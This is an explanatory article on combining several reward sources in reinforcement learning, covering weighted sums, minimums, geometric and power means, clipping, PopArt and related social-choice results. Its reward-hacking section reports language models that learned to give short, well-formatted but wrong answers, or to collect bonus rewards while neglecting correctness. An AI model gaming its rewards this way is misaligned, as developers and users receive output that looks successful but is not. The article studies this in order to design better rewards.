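# Combining several rewards in reinforcement learning: sums, minimums, geometric means, and how bounds decide which reward dominates

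## Training on several rewards, and what it means for one to dominate

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a program or a person scores the result with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that highly rewarded actions become more frequent. Developers use the method to train game players, machine controllers and chat assistants. The standard algorithms accept one number per action, but developers often have several goals. For example, they may want an answer to be correct, short, safe and properly formatted, and have a separate score for each. They then need a rule to combine the scores into one number, and the choice of rule can determine which behaviour the system learns. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as an engineering choice that developers tune for each project, on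 the assumption that some setting will work.

### From a reward to a change of behaviour

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic terms with the example of a thermostat learning to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is switching the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly.

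The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Many algorithms also multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. The algorithm improves the policy by using each action's advantage, which is how much better the action did than a reference level. Suppose, with invented figures, that from 65°F the random policy gets an average return of 6, with 8 when the heater goes on and 4 when it stays off. If the average is the reference level, switching the heater on has an advantage of +2 and leaving it off has an advantage of −2. The algorithm makes switching on more likely and leaving it off less likely, by an amount that grows with the size of the advantage. After many episodes, the policy turns the heater on when the room is cold.

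For a language model, most of this reduces to one step. In Lambert's description, the prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and one reward covers the whole response, so the return equals the reward. The policy is the model's distribution over responses. A common reference level is the average reward of several responses to the same prompt.

If every response to a prompt earns five extra points, the average also rises by five and no advantage changes. Training depends on how rewards differ between responses, so a reward that is equally high for every response has no effect on training.

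### Where several rewards come from

A source is one of the rewards being combined. Some sources stand for different goals. Shelton (2000), in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, mentions elevator scheduling, where the number of people served per minute competes with the average wait, and portfolio management, where profit competes with risk. Other sources stand for different users. Shelton imagines a home entertainment system that picks television programmes and that each resident can reward using their own dial.

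Several sources may also be imperfect measures of one goal. Nobody can measure the helpfulness of an answer directly, so a developer may train several reward models, networks that learn from preference data to score responses, and hope that their errors differ. Other sources are helper bonuses, which the developer adds to steer training or block unwanted behavior, and there can be many of these. According to the *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), the reward for OCRia-1, a model that transcribes document pages, has thirty-four components, twelve of which are penalties for things like running past the end of the page.

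### Shelton's problem

The obvious way to combine rewards from several sources is to add them. Shelton objected that a sum discards information. For example, if the entertainment system earns a reward of 2 because two people are watching, it can't tell from the total which two. The dials add another problem, because a resident who hands out rewards twice as large as everyone else's gets twice the control over the television under a sum, and nothing about the resident's preferences justifies that. The system can compare rewards from the same resident to tell which of two policies that resident prefers, but those rewards are not comparable with another resident's.

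His algorithm therefore limits each source's influence. It first tries out different policies and fits a model of each source's return, consisting of the policy that maximizes the return, how much each state matters to the return, and a scale and an offset. The scale and offset don't affect the later steps, so doubling every reward from one source has no effect, but more complicated distortions of the rewards would still alter the fit. Next, each source gets one unit of votes to spread over states and actions, and the agent's policy is the average of the votes. The algorithm sets each source's votes to be the best reply to all the others and repeats until it reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no source could do better by changing its own votes.

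Shelton tested this on a simulated maze with two loops that meet at a junction. One source gives a reward when the agent passes a one-way door on the left loop, and the other when it passes a one-way door on the right. Summing the two rewards makes it optimal to circle one loop forever, so the agent has no reason to visit the other. Averaging the two sources' ideal policies makes the agent dither around the junction. Under the voting scheme, both sources put most of their votes on the junction, where their preferred directions differ. The agent picked a direction at random there, then went quickly around the chosen loop. When Shelton removed one source, the policy adapted without further training.

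The scheme still weights the sources, because it gives each one an equal vote. Equal votes are obviously right only when the sources are people with equal claims, and make less sense for correctness and tidy formatting. Shelton also conceded that his model of returns works best when each source has a single best policy. The language-model work described by Li and colleagues mostly still combines the rewards into a single number and looks for a better formula for doing so.

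### The rules

The rewards from K sources form a vector r = (r_1, ..., r_K). An aggregation rule f turns this vector into one number, the aggregate reward f(r). Each source may have bounds, a lowest and a highest value. Some bounds are natural, as when a check returns only 0 or 1. The developer can impose others by clipping the source or passing it through a curve that flattens out.

| Rule | Aggregate reward f(r) | What the developer sets |
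|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w_1 r_1 + ... + w_K r_K | a weight w_i for each source |
| Minimum | the smallest of r_1, ..., r_K | nothing further |
| Geometric mean | (r_1 × ... × r_K)^(1/K), for sources that are never negative | nothing further, or a weight per source as an exponent |
| Clipped sum | w_1 c_1 + ... + w_K c_K, where c_i is r_i held between a_i and b_i | weights and the bounds a_i and b_i |
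| Sigmoid-transformed sum | w_1 s_1 + ... + w_K s_K, where s_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − m_i)/h_i)) | weights, a midpoint m_i and a width h_i |
| Gate | r_1 + r_2 if r_1 ≥ t, otherwise r_1 alone | the threshold t |

Published methods include several variants of these rules. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), on ranking sets of recommended items, puts a small positive floor under each source so that one very low score cannot bring the geometric mean to zero. *C-MORAL* (2026), on designing molecules, names a smooth version of the minimum as an alternative to the geometric mean. The gate in the table follows *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which counts the reward from an easy source only once a harder one has reached a set score. When every source is a pass-or-fail check scored 0 or 1, the minimum and the geometric mean both equal 1 if all checks pass and 0 otherwise. *Policy Optimization With Multiple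 Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) calls this an all-pass reward and notes the drawback that a response passing nine checks out of ten scores no higher than one passing none.

In a weighted sum, a high score on one reward can make up for a low score on another, and the weights determine by how much. If r_1 has weight 1 and r_2 has weight 2, gaining one point on r_2 offsets losing two points on r_1.

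### Two measures of dominance

A source dominates when it largely decides which behaviour gets the higher aggregate reward. One way to look for dominance is to calculate each source's marginal effect, the derivative of f with respect to r_i, which is how much the aggregate changes per small increase in that source when the others stay fixed. The marginal effect is w_i in a weighted sum, while in a clipped sum it is w_i between the bounds and zero beyond them. A source is in saturation when it is near a bound where further improvement barely changes the reward. *DVAO* (2026), which proposes a training algorithm for several rewards, uses a similar measure, the derivative of the combined advantage with respect to one raw reward.

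The marginal effect gives the value of one unit of a source. It leaves out how many units are in play. For a weighted sum S, the variance share does take that into account:

share of source i = w_i Cov(r_i, S) / Var(S)

Var(S) measures how much the aggregate reward varies across the policy's current responses, and the covariance measures how much r_i moves with the aggregate. The shares sum to 1.

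Suppose two independent sources, r_1 and r_2, each have a weight of 1, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 2. Their variances are 0.01 and 4, and because the sources are independent, the variance of the sum is 4.01. A one-unit increase in either source raises the sum by one unit, but r_2 accounts for 4/4.01 of the variance, about 99.75%, and r_1 for only 0.25%. If both sources are normally distributed, the sum ranks a random pair of responses in the same order as r_2 about 98.4% of the time, and in the same order as r_1 about 51.6% of the time, barely above chance. Doubling the weight on r_1 would raise its share of the variance to only about 1%. To make the shares equal, r_1 would need twenty times the weight of r_2.

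This is why a source's influence depends on more than its stated weight. The weight multiplies the variation in the source's scores, so a source that gives every response the same score has no influence at any weight. Bounds limit this variation, because the standard deviation of a source's scores can't exceed half the distance between its bounds. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, the format source runs from 0 to 1 and the correctness source from −3 to 3, so their standard deviations before weighting can be at most 0.5 and 3. The actual values may be much lower, since a source's scores may cover only a small part of its range.

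Statisticians met the same problem in league tables. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) traces the variance share, under the name "effective weight", to work on psychological testing by Stanley and Wang in 1968. It gives the example of a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration with equal weights. If publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1 each, all uncorrelated, publications account for seven ninths of the variance in the total score. The shares can still be unequal after all three are rescaled to equal variance. If teaching and administration then have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, publications account for about 23% of the variance and the other two for about 39% each, because teaching and administration tend to rise together.

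Paruolo and colleagues criticize this measure because a source that tends to fall when the rest of the sum rises can have a negative share, and a negative share of variance is hard to interpret. They prefer the fraction by which the variance of the index would shrink, on average, if one variable were held fixed. This fraction can never be negative, and it also works for nonlinear relationships. For independent sources in a weighted sum, the two measures agree.

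Language-model training shows the same gap between weight and influence. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* describes a training run in which the formatting term became the largest contributor to the ranking of responses within ten steps. The table term's contribution halved, and the table scores got worse. The report's explanation is that a term with a small weight can dominate if its variance is large, while a term that barely varies rarely decides the ranking.

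However, making one reward dominate by giving it more weight can lower the model's score on that same reward. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment on models that write formal descriptions of a workflow. Giving syntactic quality 60% of the weight produced a syntax score of 0.662, against 0.926 under the reward function used for comparison. The paper's conjecture is that the starting policy's outputs were already much alike in syntax, so ranking them mainly by syntax gave a weak and unstable signal.

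Neither measure captures how easily the model can earn reward from a source. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training, describes a sum of correctness and four bonuses for behaving like a good agent, such as keeping costs down. Each part is rewarded independently, and looking like a good agent is often easier than being right, so the model can collect the bonuses and neglect correctness. A variance share computed on the first day of training would not reveal this, because it describes only the responses the model gives at that point.

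### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the outcome it was meant to stand for gets worse. Li and colleagues use a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, in which the true reward is what the developer actually wants. A measured reward and a true reward are a hackable pair if one policy scores lower than another on the measured reward but higher on the true one.

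Sometimes a single reward source is faulty. Before training OCRia-1, its developers tested their reward terms on constructed answers. Some terms returned a fixed middle score when they had nothing to compare, which gave an empty page a quarter of the summed score. A check on reading order had a similar flaw, since an empty sequence is trivially in order. These sources were invalid because they could reward an output that had none of the quality they were supposed to measure. The remedy is to fix the source, so the developers made terms return zero when they had nothing to compare.

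In other cases, each reward measures what it should, but the combination fails. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model on mathematics with equal weights for accuracy, format and length control. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together must therefore have risen from about 1.19 to 1.88, out of a possible 2. The model had learned to give wrong answers that were short and correctly formatted. Fixing the format check would not have helped, because it was already scoring those answers correctly.

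It is less clear that the sum ranked the responses wrongly here, because a short, tidy and correct answer would have earned 3, more than the 2 that the model was collecting. Yuan and colleagues describe how training can fail to reach that better answer because, once nearly all responses are wrong, few correct ones remain to reinforce. Li and colleagues use the term multi-reward hacking only when the policy with the highest possible aggregate reward has a lower true reward than some policy with a lower aggregate reward. A better search for correct answers might fix the problem Yuan and colleagues describe, but in a case that meets Li and colleagues' definition, it would only reach the wrong optimum sooner. Both descriptions also assume that the developer wanted accuracy most, a preference that equal weights do not express.

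## One small example under four rules and several choices of bounds

Suppose a language model gives three responses to one prompt, and two sources score each response from 0 to 1, one giving q for quality and the other s for style. Response X is correct but clumsily written, with q = 0.9 and s = 0.2. Response Y gets 0.5 on both. Response Z is very well written but mostly wrong, with q = 0.1 and s = 0.95.

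X has the highest sum, 1.10, ahead of Z at 1.05 and Y at 1.00. With the average of 1.05 as the reference level, X has an advantage of +0.05 and Y of −0.05, so training makes X more common and Y rarer. Under the minimum or the geometric mean, Y has the highest reward, so training makes Y more common instead. In the sum, X's 0.4 lead over Y in quality outweighs its 0.3 deficit in style. In the minimum, X's quality has no effect because style is its lower score.

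The table shows how the results change when the developer records s differently but keeps the same responses. Each cell lists the aggregate rewards of X, Y and Z in that order, then the winner.

| Style score | Sum | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 1.10, 1.00, 1.05: X | 0.20, 0.50, 0.10: Y | 0.42, 0.50, 0.31: Y |
| Times 10 | 2.90, 5.50, 9.60: Z | 0.90, 0.50, 0.10: X | 1.34, 1.58, 0.97: Y |
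| Plus 1 | 2.10, 2.00, 2.05: X | 0.90, 0.50, 0.10: X | 1.04, 0.87, 0.44: X |
| Times 10, then clipped at 1 | 1.90, 1.50, 1.10: X | 0.90, 0.50, 0.10: X | 0.95, 0.71, 0.32: X |

### Changing the unit of one source

Scoring style out of 10 instead of 1 multiplies s by 10. The sum now ranks the responses Z, Y, X, their order on style. The minimum ranks them X, Y, Z, their order on quality, because style is no longer any response's lower score. The geometric mean still ranks them Y, X, Z.

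Z overtakes X in the sum once the developer multiplies s by more than about 1.07, far less than tenfold. Under the minimum, Y stays ahead for any multiplier between 0.2 and 2.5. Above 2.5, X wins. Below 0.2, style is the lower score for both X and Y, so Z wins.

Widening a source's range makes it less likely to set the minimum if scores run upwards from zero, but more likely if they run downwards. Suppose both sources are penalties that run from −1 to 0, so that every score in the example is 1 lower. Y still has the highest minimum. But multiplying the style penalty by 10 gives minimums of −8, −5 and −0.9, so Z wins.

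*Two is better than one* (2026) reports a case in language-model training where one reward dominated another because of its scale. The paper combines a cluster-voting score, which lies between 0 and 1, with a self-certainty score, whose size depends on the model's vocabulary. When the training algorithm added the raw scores and normalised afterwards, self-certainty dominated the gradient (the direction and size of the update) by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy was lower.

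Li and colleagues call an aggregation rule symmetric if swapping the scores of two sources never changes the result. The equal-weight sum, the minimum and the geometric mean are all symmetric. These rules treat the numbers equally, but the numbers depend on the units, so one source can still dominate the result.

The example also produces the negative variance shares that Paruolo and colleagues criticise. If the policy gives the three responses equally often, q's share of the variance in the original sum is 400% and s's is −300%, because q and s vary in opposite directions and nearly cancel.

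### Moving zero, and setting a bound

Adding 1 to s raises every sum by 1 and changes no advantage, but it changes the winner under the minimum and the geometric mean. Under the minimum, style again stops being the lower score. Under the geometric mean, the winner depends on the ratio between scores, and Y's style score falls from 2.5 times X's to 1.25 times X's. Adding 0.18 to s is enough to put X ahead under this rule. A developer who adds a constant to keep scores above zero therefore also changes how much a low score from one source reduces the combined reward.

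Clipping shows the effect of a bound most directly. After multiplication by 10, the style scores are 2, 5 and 9.5. An upper bound of 1 gives every response s = 1, so style is saturated and quality alone decides the winner under all three rules. With no bound, style decides the sum. At some intermediate bounds, neither reward alone decides it. If the developer clips s at 5, for example, the sums are 2.9, 5.5 and 5.1, and Y wins. Under the sum, X wins for any bound below 2.4, Y for any bound between 2.4 and 5.4, and Z for any bound above that. A developer might choose the bound only to remove outliers, but that choice can make any of the three responses the target of training.

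### What each rule ignores

In this table, G is the geometric mean and K is the number of sources.

| Rule | Changes that never alter the ranking | Marginal effect of source i | Compensation | Zero and negative scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Adding a separate constant to each source; multiplying all sources by one positive number | w_i | Unlimited, at a fixed rate | No special effect |
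| Minimum | Applying one increasing function to all sources | 1 for the lowest source, 0 for the rest | None | No special effect |
| Geometric mean | Multiplying each source by its own positive number | G/(K r_i) | In proportion: doubling one source makes up for halving another | A single zero makes the aggregate 0; negative scores break the rule |
| Clipped or sigmoid-transformed sum | None in general, if the bounds or curves stay fixed | w_i times the slope of the curve at r_i | Limited by the height of each curve | No special effect |

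Adding a constant a_i to each source adds w_1 a_1 + ... + w_K a_K to the weighted sum of every response, and multiplying every source by the same number multiplies every total by that number. Multiplying one source by b has the same effect as multiplying its weight by b, so changing a source's unit in a weighted sum is equivalent to changing its weight.

Applying the same increasing function φ to every score doesn't change how the minimum ranks outcomes, because the lowest of φ(r_1), ..., φ(r_K) is φ of the lowest score. Raising the lowest score by a small amount raises the minimum by the same amount, while raising any other score has no effect. If two scores tie for lowest, raising only one of them has no effect either.

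For the geometric mean, multiplying each source i by b_i multiplies G by (b_1 × ... × b_K)^(1/K), which is the same factor for every response. This is why *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends the rule to developers who don't want to tune relative scales. Because a coefficient on a source doesn't change the ranking, a developer who wants to give a source more weight has to use an exponent. Differentiating log G = (log r_1 + ... + log r_K)/K with respect to r_i gives (1/G) ∂G/∂r_i = 1/(K r_i), so ∂G/∂r_i = G/(K r_i). For response X, this marginal effect is 0.24 for quality and 1.06 for style, so a small gain in style raises G about 4.5 times as much as an equal gain in quality. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the same pattern for a product of long-run returns, where the gradient divides each source's reward by that source's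 current value.

The geometric mean doesn't work with negative scores because two negatives multiply to a positive. A response that scores −0.5 on both sources would get the same aggregate as Y.

For the saturating rules, the chain rule gives the derivative of the combined reward with respect to a score as the weight times the slope of the curve. A sigmoid with midpoint m and width h has slope σ(1 − σ)/h, where σ is its value at that score. With m = 5 and h = 1, the slope is 0.25 at Y's style score of 5 and 0.011 at Z's 9.5, so a small gain in style raises the combined reward 23 times as much for Y as for Z.

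Shelton's objection that a sum discards information, which Yuan and colleagues also raise, applies to every rule that returns one number. The rules differ in which combinations of scores they treat as equal. The minimum, for example, gives 0.5 both to a response with scores of 0.5 and 0.5 and to one with scores of 0.5 and 1.

### An experiment with molecules

*C-MORAL* compares several rules on the task of editing a molecule so that its weak properties improve and its good ones stay as they are. Before reinforcement learning, the paper's Mistral-based model succeeded on 33.7% of molecules. Training on the arithmetic mean of the property scores lowered that to 24.2%, and the edited molecules kept much less of their original structure. Training on the geometric mean raised the success rate to 39.7%, or to 48.9% when each property was first passed through a sigmoid centred on its target.

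The paper concludes that an arithmetic mean lets the model over-optimise easy properties at the expense of the others. That is plausible, but the raw properties also had very different scales, and no run averaged the sigmoid-transformed scores. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the harm came from letting high scores compensate for low ones and how much came from the mismatched scales.

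Much of the sigmoid's benefit probably comes from the shape of its curve, which rewards progress most near the target and gives little for overshooting it. Consistent with this, the sigmoid lowered the average relative improvement in the weak properties from 108.4 to 96.1 under the geometric mean, even as more molecules met all the requirements. The paper's explanation, that the sigmoid stops properties with wide ranges from dominating, also has a gap, because a change of units alone cannot alter the ranking under a geometric mean. A second version of the method removes differences in both unit and zero point by subtracting each property's group mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and the sigmoid still raised its success from 37.3% to 47.0%.

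### Why no rule ignores every change of scale

Under the conditions below, a rule whose ranking never depends on the unit or zero point of any source would let one source dominate completely. This follows from a result in welfare economics, with people's utilities in place of reward sources. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, considered rankings of three or more options. They required that an option rank higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and that the comparison of two options depend only on people's utilities for those two. If the ranking must also stay the same when each person's scale and zero point change separately, the only rules left are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences decide.

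Weaker demands allow the familiar rules. If only the zero points may change separately, and the rule must treat everyone alike, d'Aspremont and Gevers show that the sum is the only possibility. If each person's multiplier may change but the zero points stay fixed, Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, find that a continuous ranking of positive utilities must follow a weighted product (a geometric mean with exponents). If utilities may also be negative, their result is again a dictatorship, specifically a strong one, which Nebel defines as a ranking in which one individual's utilities determine every comparison, including ties.

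So the sum suits sources with comparable units and arbitrary zero points. The geometric mean suits positive sources with meaningful zeros and arbitrary units. If neither the units nor the zeros are meaningful, the developer has to supply the missing information, for example by choosing bounds.

Normalisation also avoids dictatorship, by dropping the requirement that a comparison of two responses depend only on those two. *MO-GRPO* (2025) rescales each source using the mean and spread of its scores within a group of responses, so changing a source's unit or zero point doesn't affect the ranking. In the example, the normalised scores sum to 0.09 for X and 0.07 for Z. If we add a fourth response with q = 0 and s = 0.5, it comes last, but Z now beats X by 0.77 to 0.21. The new response widens the spread of the quality scores and narrows that of the style scores, so a point of style counts for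 more relative to a point of quality.

### Why no weights make Y win a sum

Y loses under the equal-weight sum, and it would lose under any other weights too. Let w be the weight on quality and 1 − w the weight on style. Y beats X if 0.5 > 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w), which requires w to be below 3/7, or about 0.43. Y beats Z if 0.5 > 0.1w + 0.95(1 − w), which requires w to be above 9/17, or about 0.53. No value of w meets both conditions.

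On a plot with quality on the horizontal axis and style on the vertical, the midpoint of the line from X to Z is (0.5, 0.575), directly above Y. The weighted sum at the midpoint is the average of the weighted sums at X and Z, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. With non-negative weights, Y's weighted sum can't exceed the midpoint's, so X or Z always does at least as well as Y.

This argument can be generalized using the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the attainable score pairs. Some corner of the hull always has the highest weighted sum, and a point below the hull's upper edge never does. Y lies below that edge but is still Pareto optimal, meaning that no other response is at least as good on both sources and better on one. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) is the paper usually cited for this limitation,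 and *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats it as well known in reinforcement learning.

A nonlinear rule can select Y. Under a geometric mean with exponents that sum to 1, Y wins for any exponent on quality between about 0.29 and 0.61. Y can also win under the Chebyshev rule, which *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) defines as the largest weighted distance from an ideal point, with smaller values being better. If the weights are equal and the ideal is a score of 1 on both sources, the largest distances for X, Y and Z are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, so Y wins. In this case the rule ranks outcomes the same way as the minimum rule, because the lowest score is the one farthest from 1. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found that a smoothed Chebyshev rule was the most robust of the rules it tested when the Pareto-optimal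 outcomes curved inwards, as they do here. It notes that the ideal point is not readily available in reinforcement learning and uses a running estimate instead.

A rule that can reach such points in theory may still not reach them in training. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that maximising a sum of logarithms, which ranks outcomes the same way a product does, is not confined to the hull. But it describes how several nonlinear rules failed inside PPO, a widely used training algorithm. One introduced more variance than PPO's limit on the size of updates could control.

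It also matters whether the developer needs each response to be balanced or only the average. A policy that gives X half the time and Z half the time averages 0.5 on quality and 0.575 on style, which is better than Y, but none of its responses is balanced. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) relies on this kind of mixing when it argues that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal average.

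### The power mean

The mean, the geometric mean and the minimum belong to one family, the power means:

M_p(r) = ((r_1^p + ... + r_K^p)/K)^(1/p)

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses this family for positive scores and values of p up to 1. At p = 1, M_p is the ordinary mean, which ranks responses as the equal-weight sum does. As p approaches 0, M_p becomes the geometric mean, because r_i^p is close to 1 + p log r_i for small p, so the logarithm of M_p approaches the average of the log r_i. As p falls towards minus infinity, M_p becomes the minimum. If m is the lowest score, M_p equals m × [((r_1/m)^p + ... + (r_K/m)^p)/K]^(1/p). For negative p, the average in square brackets lies between 1/K and 1, so its 1/p power approaches 1 as p falls.

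Lowering p never raises the power mean of a given set of scores. X gets 0.55 at p = 1, 0.42 at p = 0, 0.33 at p = −1 and 0.20 as p approaches −∞. Y has equal scores, so it gets 0.5 at every p and beats X when p is below about 0.6.

The parameter p controls how much a high reward from one source can make up for a low reward from another. The marginal effect of source i is (1/K)(M_p/r_i)^(1−p), so for X a small gain in style is worth 4.5^(1−p) times as much as an equal gain in quality. This ratio is 1 at p = 1, 4.5 at p = 0 and about 20 at p = −1. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) describes a version with a separate weight for each source. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses the average, the geometric mean and the minimum to combine several parties' preferences when training a language model.

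Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, shows why this family keeps appearing. He starts with continuous, symmetric rankings in which a response moves up whenever any one of its scores rises, then adds three conditions, stated here for reward sources. First, if two responses have the same score on one source, the level of that score should not affect their comparison. Second, multiplying all scores by the same number should not change the ranking. Third, moving points from a higher-scoring source to a lower-scoring one should never make a response worse, provided the amount moved is no more than the gap between them. Only the power means with finite p up to 1 give rankings that meet all these conditions. The conditions do not fix p, and *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) likewise lists every power as admissible when all scores share a zero and a unit.

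The minimum is the limiting case of the family, and it fails the first condition. Suppose a third source, for safety, gives X and Y 0.05 each. Both minimums are then 0.05, and the rule no longer ranks Y above X. If every response in the group is stuck at the same low safety score, all the advantages are zero, and training stops improving quality and style as well as safety. Economists avoid the tie with a rule called leximin, which compares the lowest scores, then the second lowest, and so on. Moulin notes that no single utility function represents leximin, which seriously limits its use in training algorithms that need one number per response.

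### One source without an upper or a lower bound

Suppose Z's style score, s, can rise without limit while its quality stays at 0.1. Z's sum passes X's once s exceeds 1, and grows by one point for each point of style. Its geometric mean passes Y's once s exceeds 2.5. The geometric mean also grows without limit, but only as the square root of s, so multiplying s by 100 multiplies it by 10. Z's minimum stays at 0.1 however high s rises. If Z's quality were exactly 0, its geometric mean would stay at 0 for any s. If the developer clips s at 1, Z's sum stops at 1.10, level with X's.

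Now suppose X's style score can fall without limit, and it drops to −1,000. The sums are −999.10, 1.00 and 1.05. Their average is −332.35, so Y and Z get advantages of 333.35 and 333.40. Training pushes strongly away from X but barely favors Z over Y. Using the minimum instead of the sum doesn't prevent this, because X's combined reward would then be −1,000.

The geometric mean requires non-negative scores, so it cannot use a score of −1,000. If X's style score instead shrinks towards zero, X's geometric mean falls from 0.42 towards 0, but no lower. Training on the logarithm of the geometric mean removes this lower bound, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as any score approaches zero. The logarithm ranks single responses in the same order, but it changes the advantages, which depend on the size of the reward as well as the ranking.

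Clipping style scores to a minimum of 0 changes the three sums to 0.90, 1.00 and 1.05, which makes the difference between Y and Z visible again. But style scores of −1 and −1,000 now earn the same reward, so the policy gains nothing by improving from −1,000 to −1.

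## Bounded scores in game playing and physical control

Reward clipping became common through video games. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues published DQN, which learned to play many Atari 2600 games with the same training settings. DQN is a neural network that estimates the return from each possible action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Because the scale of scores differs greatly between games, Mnih and colleagues clipped every reward to between −1 and 1.

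*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) examined the drawbacks of clipping rewards. Clipping has none in Pong, because every reward already lies within the bounds. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze and can sometimes eat the ghosts that chase her. According to the paper, a pellet earns 25 points and a ghost between 100 and 1,600, but after clipping each earns 1.

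Suppose one path leads to ten pellets worth 25 points each, and another leads to three pellets and a ghost worth 1,600 points. The first path earns 250 points in the game and the second earns 1,675. Clipping each reward to at most 1 changes these totals to 10 and 4, so training favours the first path. When every reward is at or above the upper bound, clipping makes the agent maximise the number of rewards instead of their total.

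Collecting many rewards regardless of their size is often a good strategy, and *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that it fits the design of many Atari games. But *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) counts reward clipping among the assumptions that designers build into an agent, and this assumption may fail in other domains.

### Rescaling the targets instead of the rewards

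Removing the clip creates a different problem, because larger rewards then cause larger updates to the network. The network learns by shrinking the gap between its estimate and a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Larger targets produce larger gaps. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that the updates to the network's earlier layers grow with the square of the targets, so doubling all the points in a game quadruples those updates. This happens because the updates depend on the gap multiplied by the last layer's weights, and both grow with the targets.

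Without clipping, typical gradient sizes across 95% of the 57 games spanned more than six orders of magnitude. A step size small enough for the high-scoring games was far too small for the others. Clipping reduced the span to almost four orders of magnitude.

Their method, PopArt, leaves the rewards alone and rescales the targets. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets Y:

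μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY, ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY², σ = √(ν − μ²)

The constant β sets how fast the averages move. The network learns to predict (Y − μ)/σ, and the algorithm multiplies the network's output by σ and then adds μ to recover the estimate in points.

Changing μ and σ would by itself change every estimate the network has already learned. For example, with μ = 20 and σ = 10, an output of 0.5 means 25 points. If one huge reward moves μ to 50 and σ to 100, the same output would mean 100 points. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer at the same moment, replacing its weights w and offset b with

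w′ = σw/σ′ and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

where the primes mark new values. The output in the example becomes −0.25, which still means 25 points.

Van Hasselt and colleagues also prove that the absolute value of a normalised target never exceeds √((1 − β)/β), which is about 100 when β is 0.0001. Unlike clipping, the rescaling preserves the order of any two targets at a given moment, so eating a ghost still counts for more than eating a pellet.

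With PopArt, typical gradient sizes for 95% of the games were within a factor of 100 of each other. The Ms. Pac-Man agent also learned to hunt ghosts. PopArt did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. Scores were scaled so that random play is 0% and a human player's score is 100%. On this scale, the median difference between PopArt and clipping was only 0.4%, but the mean difference was 34%, so a few games must have improved by a lot.

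In some games, the PopArt agent scored lower than the agent trained on clipped rewards. In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and moves the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved, and scored more in the long run. Both agents discounted later rewards so heavily that they planned only about a dozen seconds ahead. Over that short a horizon, maximising the true points led to a lower final score than maximising the number of hits.

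### Many games in one network

In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained one network on all 57 games at once. The update from each game is proportional to the return minus the network's estimate of it, so games with large returns change the shared network more, much as large rewards dominate a weighted sum. The running mean of the targets passed 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never rose above 15 in Bowling.

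Clipping rewards only partly evens out the games' influence over the network. A game that gives a reward every second still produces much larger returns than one that gives a reward every minute, even if each reward is 1. Returns also grow as the agent gets better at a game, which gives that game more influence.

Hessel and colleagues therefore kept a separate μ and σ for each game and gave the network a separate value estimate for each. All games shared one policy, and the network had to identify the game from the screen. They built on IMPALA, an existing system for training on many tasks in parallel. The table gives the median score across the games, where 100% is again a human player's score.

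| Rewards in training | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Unclipped | 0.3% | 107.0% |

IMPALA with separate value estimates but no rescaling did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so the gain didn't come from those estimates. On a second benchmark, 30 three-dimensional tasks with more uniform rewards, PopArt raised the mean test score from 58.4% to 72.8%.

Like Shelton's equal votes, this method gives every game about the same influence, which suits a benchmark that counts all games equally.

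One experiment suggests that PopArt handles large rewards better than small ones. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) multiplied all rewards in a simple catching game by 1,000. The average score of a standard algorithm fell from 0.993 to 0.002, while the same algorithm with PopArt scored 0.996. When the paper instead divided the rewards by 1,000, both versions stayed close to random play. PopArt's formulas treat large and small targets alike, so the cause is probably elsewhere in the training setup, but the experiment does not show what it is.

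### DreamerV3: a logarithm and a floor

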